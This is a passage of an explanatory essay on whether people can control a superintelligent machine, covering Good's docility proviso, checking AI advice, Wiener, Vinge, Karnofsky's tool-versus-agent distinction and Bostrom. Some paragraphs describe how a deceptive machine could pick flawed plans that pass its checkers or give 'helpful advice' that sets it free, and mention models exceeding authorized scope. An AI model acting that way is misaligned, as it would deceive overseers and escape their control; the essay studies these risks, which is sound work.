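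Biology has no equivalent of Lean. On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", an enzyme system with repeats like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind gene editing (Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026)). The company had asked for interesting examples of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Nobody knows yet what the system does, and outside scientists quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* call the findings preliminary.

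Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputes that Claude made the discovery on its own. He says his group had been sharing its research with Claude, and he calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Two groups searching similar DNA data might find the same pattern, so the similarity does not prove that Claude used his work. But if Claude did use it, the case is much weaker evidence that machines can make discoveries without people.

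Two mathematicians made a similar complaint about the Navier–Stokes solution, alleging that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had argued in August that naming people as authors of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent the system's contribution. That is reasonable, but it would be just as misleading to credit a machine with discovering something people largely worked out.

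The mathematics is fairly strong evidence that machines can now find results that people had failed to find. For now, people have to decide whether a result is correct, new and the one they wanted. Under Good's docility proviso, they would have to judge the machine's advice about how to control it in the same way.

### Asking the machine how to control it

Under the docility proviso, people have to trust what the machine tells them about how to control it, but a machine that was not docile would have the most to gain by misleading them on that subject.

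Asking a machine how to keep it honest is not quite circular, because a machine that is honest today could explain how to keep it honest after its next upgrade. But people would first need a reason, other than the machine's own assurance, to believe that it is honest today.

Good's Bayes factor shows how much it matters whether people can check the machine's advice. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the advice is sound. If unsound advice would look just as convincing, the Bayes factor is 1, and reading the advice leaves them at 90%. Suppose instead that they have a test that sound advice always passes and unsound advice passes only one time in ten. A pass has a Bayes factor of 10, which raises the odds that the advice is sound from 9:1 to 90:1, a probability of about 99%.

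An optimist can reply that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, a machine could propose a method of control together with a proof, and people could check the proof with software like Lean even if they couldn't have invented the method or the proof themselves.

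The Yang–Mills case shows one limit of this reply. Physicists had a careful written statement of the problem and still had to argue about whether the formal theorem matched it. There is no agreed formal statement of "people remain in control", so a valid proof might guarantee something slightly different from what people wanted.

Other advice cannot be checked by reading it. If the machine recommends a way to control a successor ten times as capable, the decisive test is to build the successor and see whether the method works. People could try the method on weaker machines first, but it might fail once a machine is capable enough to get around it.

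Checking is also harder when the machine is trying to deceive the checkers. Suppose that only 1% of flawed plans get past them. Such checking works well against honest mistakes, but a machine that drew up 1,000 flawed plans and could predict the checkers' verdicts could choose from the ten or so that would pass.

Even a correct verdict may come too late. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave this warning five years before Good's paper. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he wrote that people might understand what a fast machine was doing only long after it had finished. He pointed out that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could already beat the people who had programmed them.

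In Wiener's examples, machines do harm without ill will. In one, an owner programs a bottle factory to maximize production and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The factory does exactly what he programmed it to do, and he can switch it off, but he lacks the information to know when. Wiener compared such an owner to a patient whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't feel where his limbs are.

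Good's proviso partly deals with this, because it requires the machine to inform people as well as obey them, but people read slowly. Good expected electronic components to send pulses about a million times as fast as neurons. If a whole machine thought that much faster than a person, it could do nearly two years of thinking in each minute its supervisor spent reading a report. People could make the machine wait for their approval, but they would then lose most of the benefit of its speed, and a competitor might not make its own machine wait.

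Wiener also doubted that docility and intelligence go together. Slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, he wrote, but a clever Greek philosopher must often have dominated the less intelligent Roman who owned him. Good's proviso would put people in the Roman's position, because they would be relying on advice they could not have worked out themselves.

Vinge objects more bluntly in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 essay, that Good's machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison makes it hard to believe that people could control the machine by outwitting it. It is less convincing about what the machine would want, because developers try to shape a machine's aims, and rabbits had no such influence on people. Geoffrey Hinton has suggested mothers and babies as a counterexample,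 since a mother looks after someone far less intelligent than she is. But mothers evolved to care about their babies, and nobody yet knows how to make a machine care about people as dependably. Mothers also don't take orders from babies, so a machine that cared about people in this way might still not be docile.

### Advisers and agents

If the danger comes from a machine acting on its own plans, developers could build one that only gives advice. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). In his terms, a *tool* works out which action would best achieve a given aim and reports it with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an *agent* does the same calculation and then takes the action.

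Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which finds and displays a fast route but does not drive the car. A driver who sees that the route crosses a flooded road can ignore it. Karnofsky thought much more powerful software could work the same way, and people could use it to study how to build a safe agent. This use is close to what Good wanted from a docile machine.

An adviser would reduce Wiener's problem, because nothing happens until a person has read the report, but it would not solve the problem of trust. Vinge had already argued that a machine shut off from the world, with masters who thought a million times more slowly, could eventually produce "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. A plan for reorganizing an economy is also much harder to judge than a route.

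Bostrom answered in *Superintelligence* that ordinary software is safe mostly because it can do so little. A tool that could solve any problem would have to search an enormous range of plans, and the plan that best met the stated aim might be one its users had never imagined and would not want. If asked how to eliminate a disease as quickly as possible, it might recommend isolating every carrier for life. People would reject that plan, but they might miss an equally bad consequence in a more complicated one.

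Bostrom also thought that the search itself might become dangerous. To find good answers, the software might have to plan its own work, for example by deciding what to calculate next or how to get more computing power. A tool could then start to behave like an agent without anyone having designed it to. He suggested that it might be safer to build an agent on purpose, because its designers would have to think about its aims. He saw some advantages in a machine that only answers questions, since people could restrict its answers, but he warned that it would give enormous power to whoever asked the questions.

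Bostrom's argument shows that calling a system a "tool" does not make it safe, but it does not show that agents are as safe as advisers. People usually have a chance to reject an adviser's bad plan before it is carried out, and they may not have that chance when an agent is already acting on one. In 2026 developers reported that some of their models had exceeded the scope people had authorized. Because those models were acting as agents, the reports support Karnofsky's preference for advisers more than Bostrom's doubts about them.

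Developers have nevertheless moved toward agents, largely because, as Branwen argued in 2016, an agent is more useful when it does not have to wait for approval. A company or country that used only an adviser would work more slowly than its rivals. By 1998, this kind of competition had led Good to suspect that people could not prevent a takeover.
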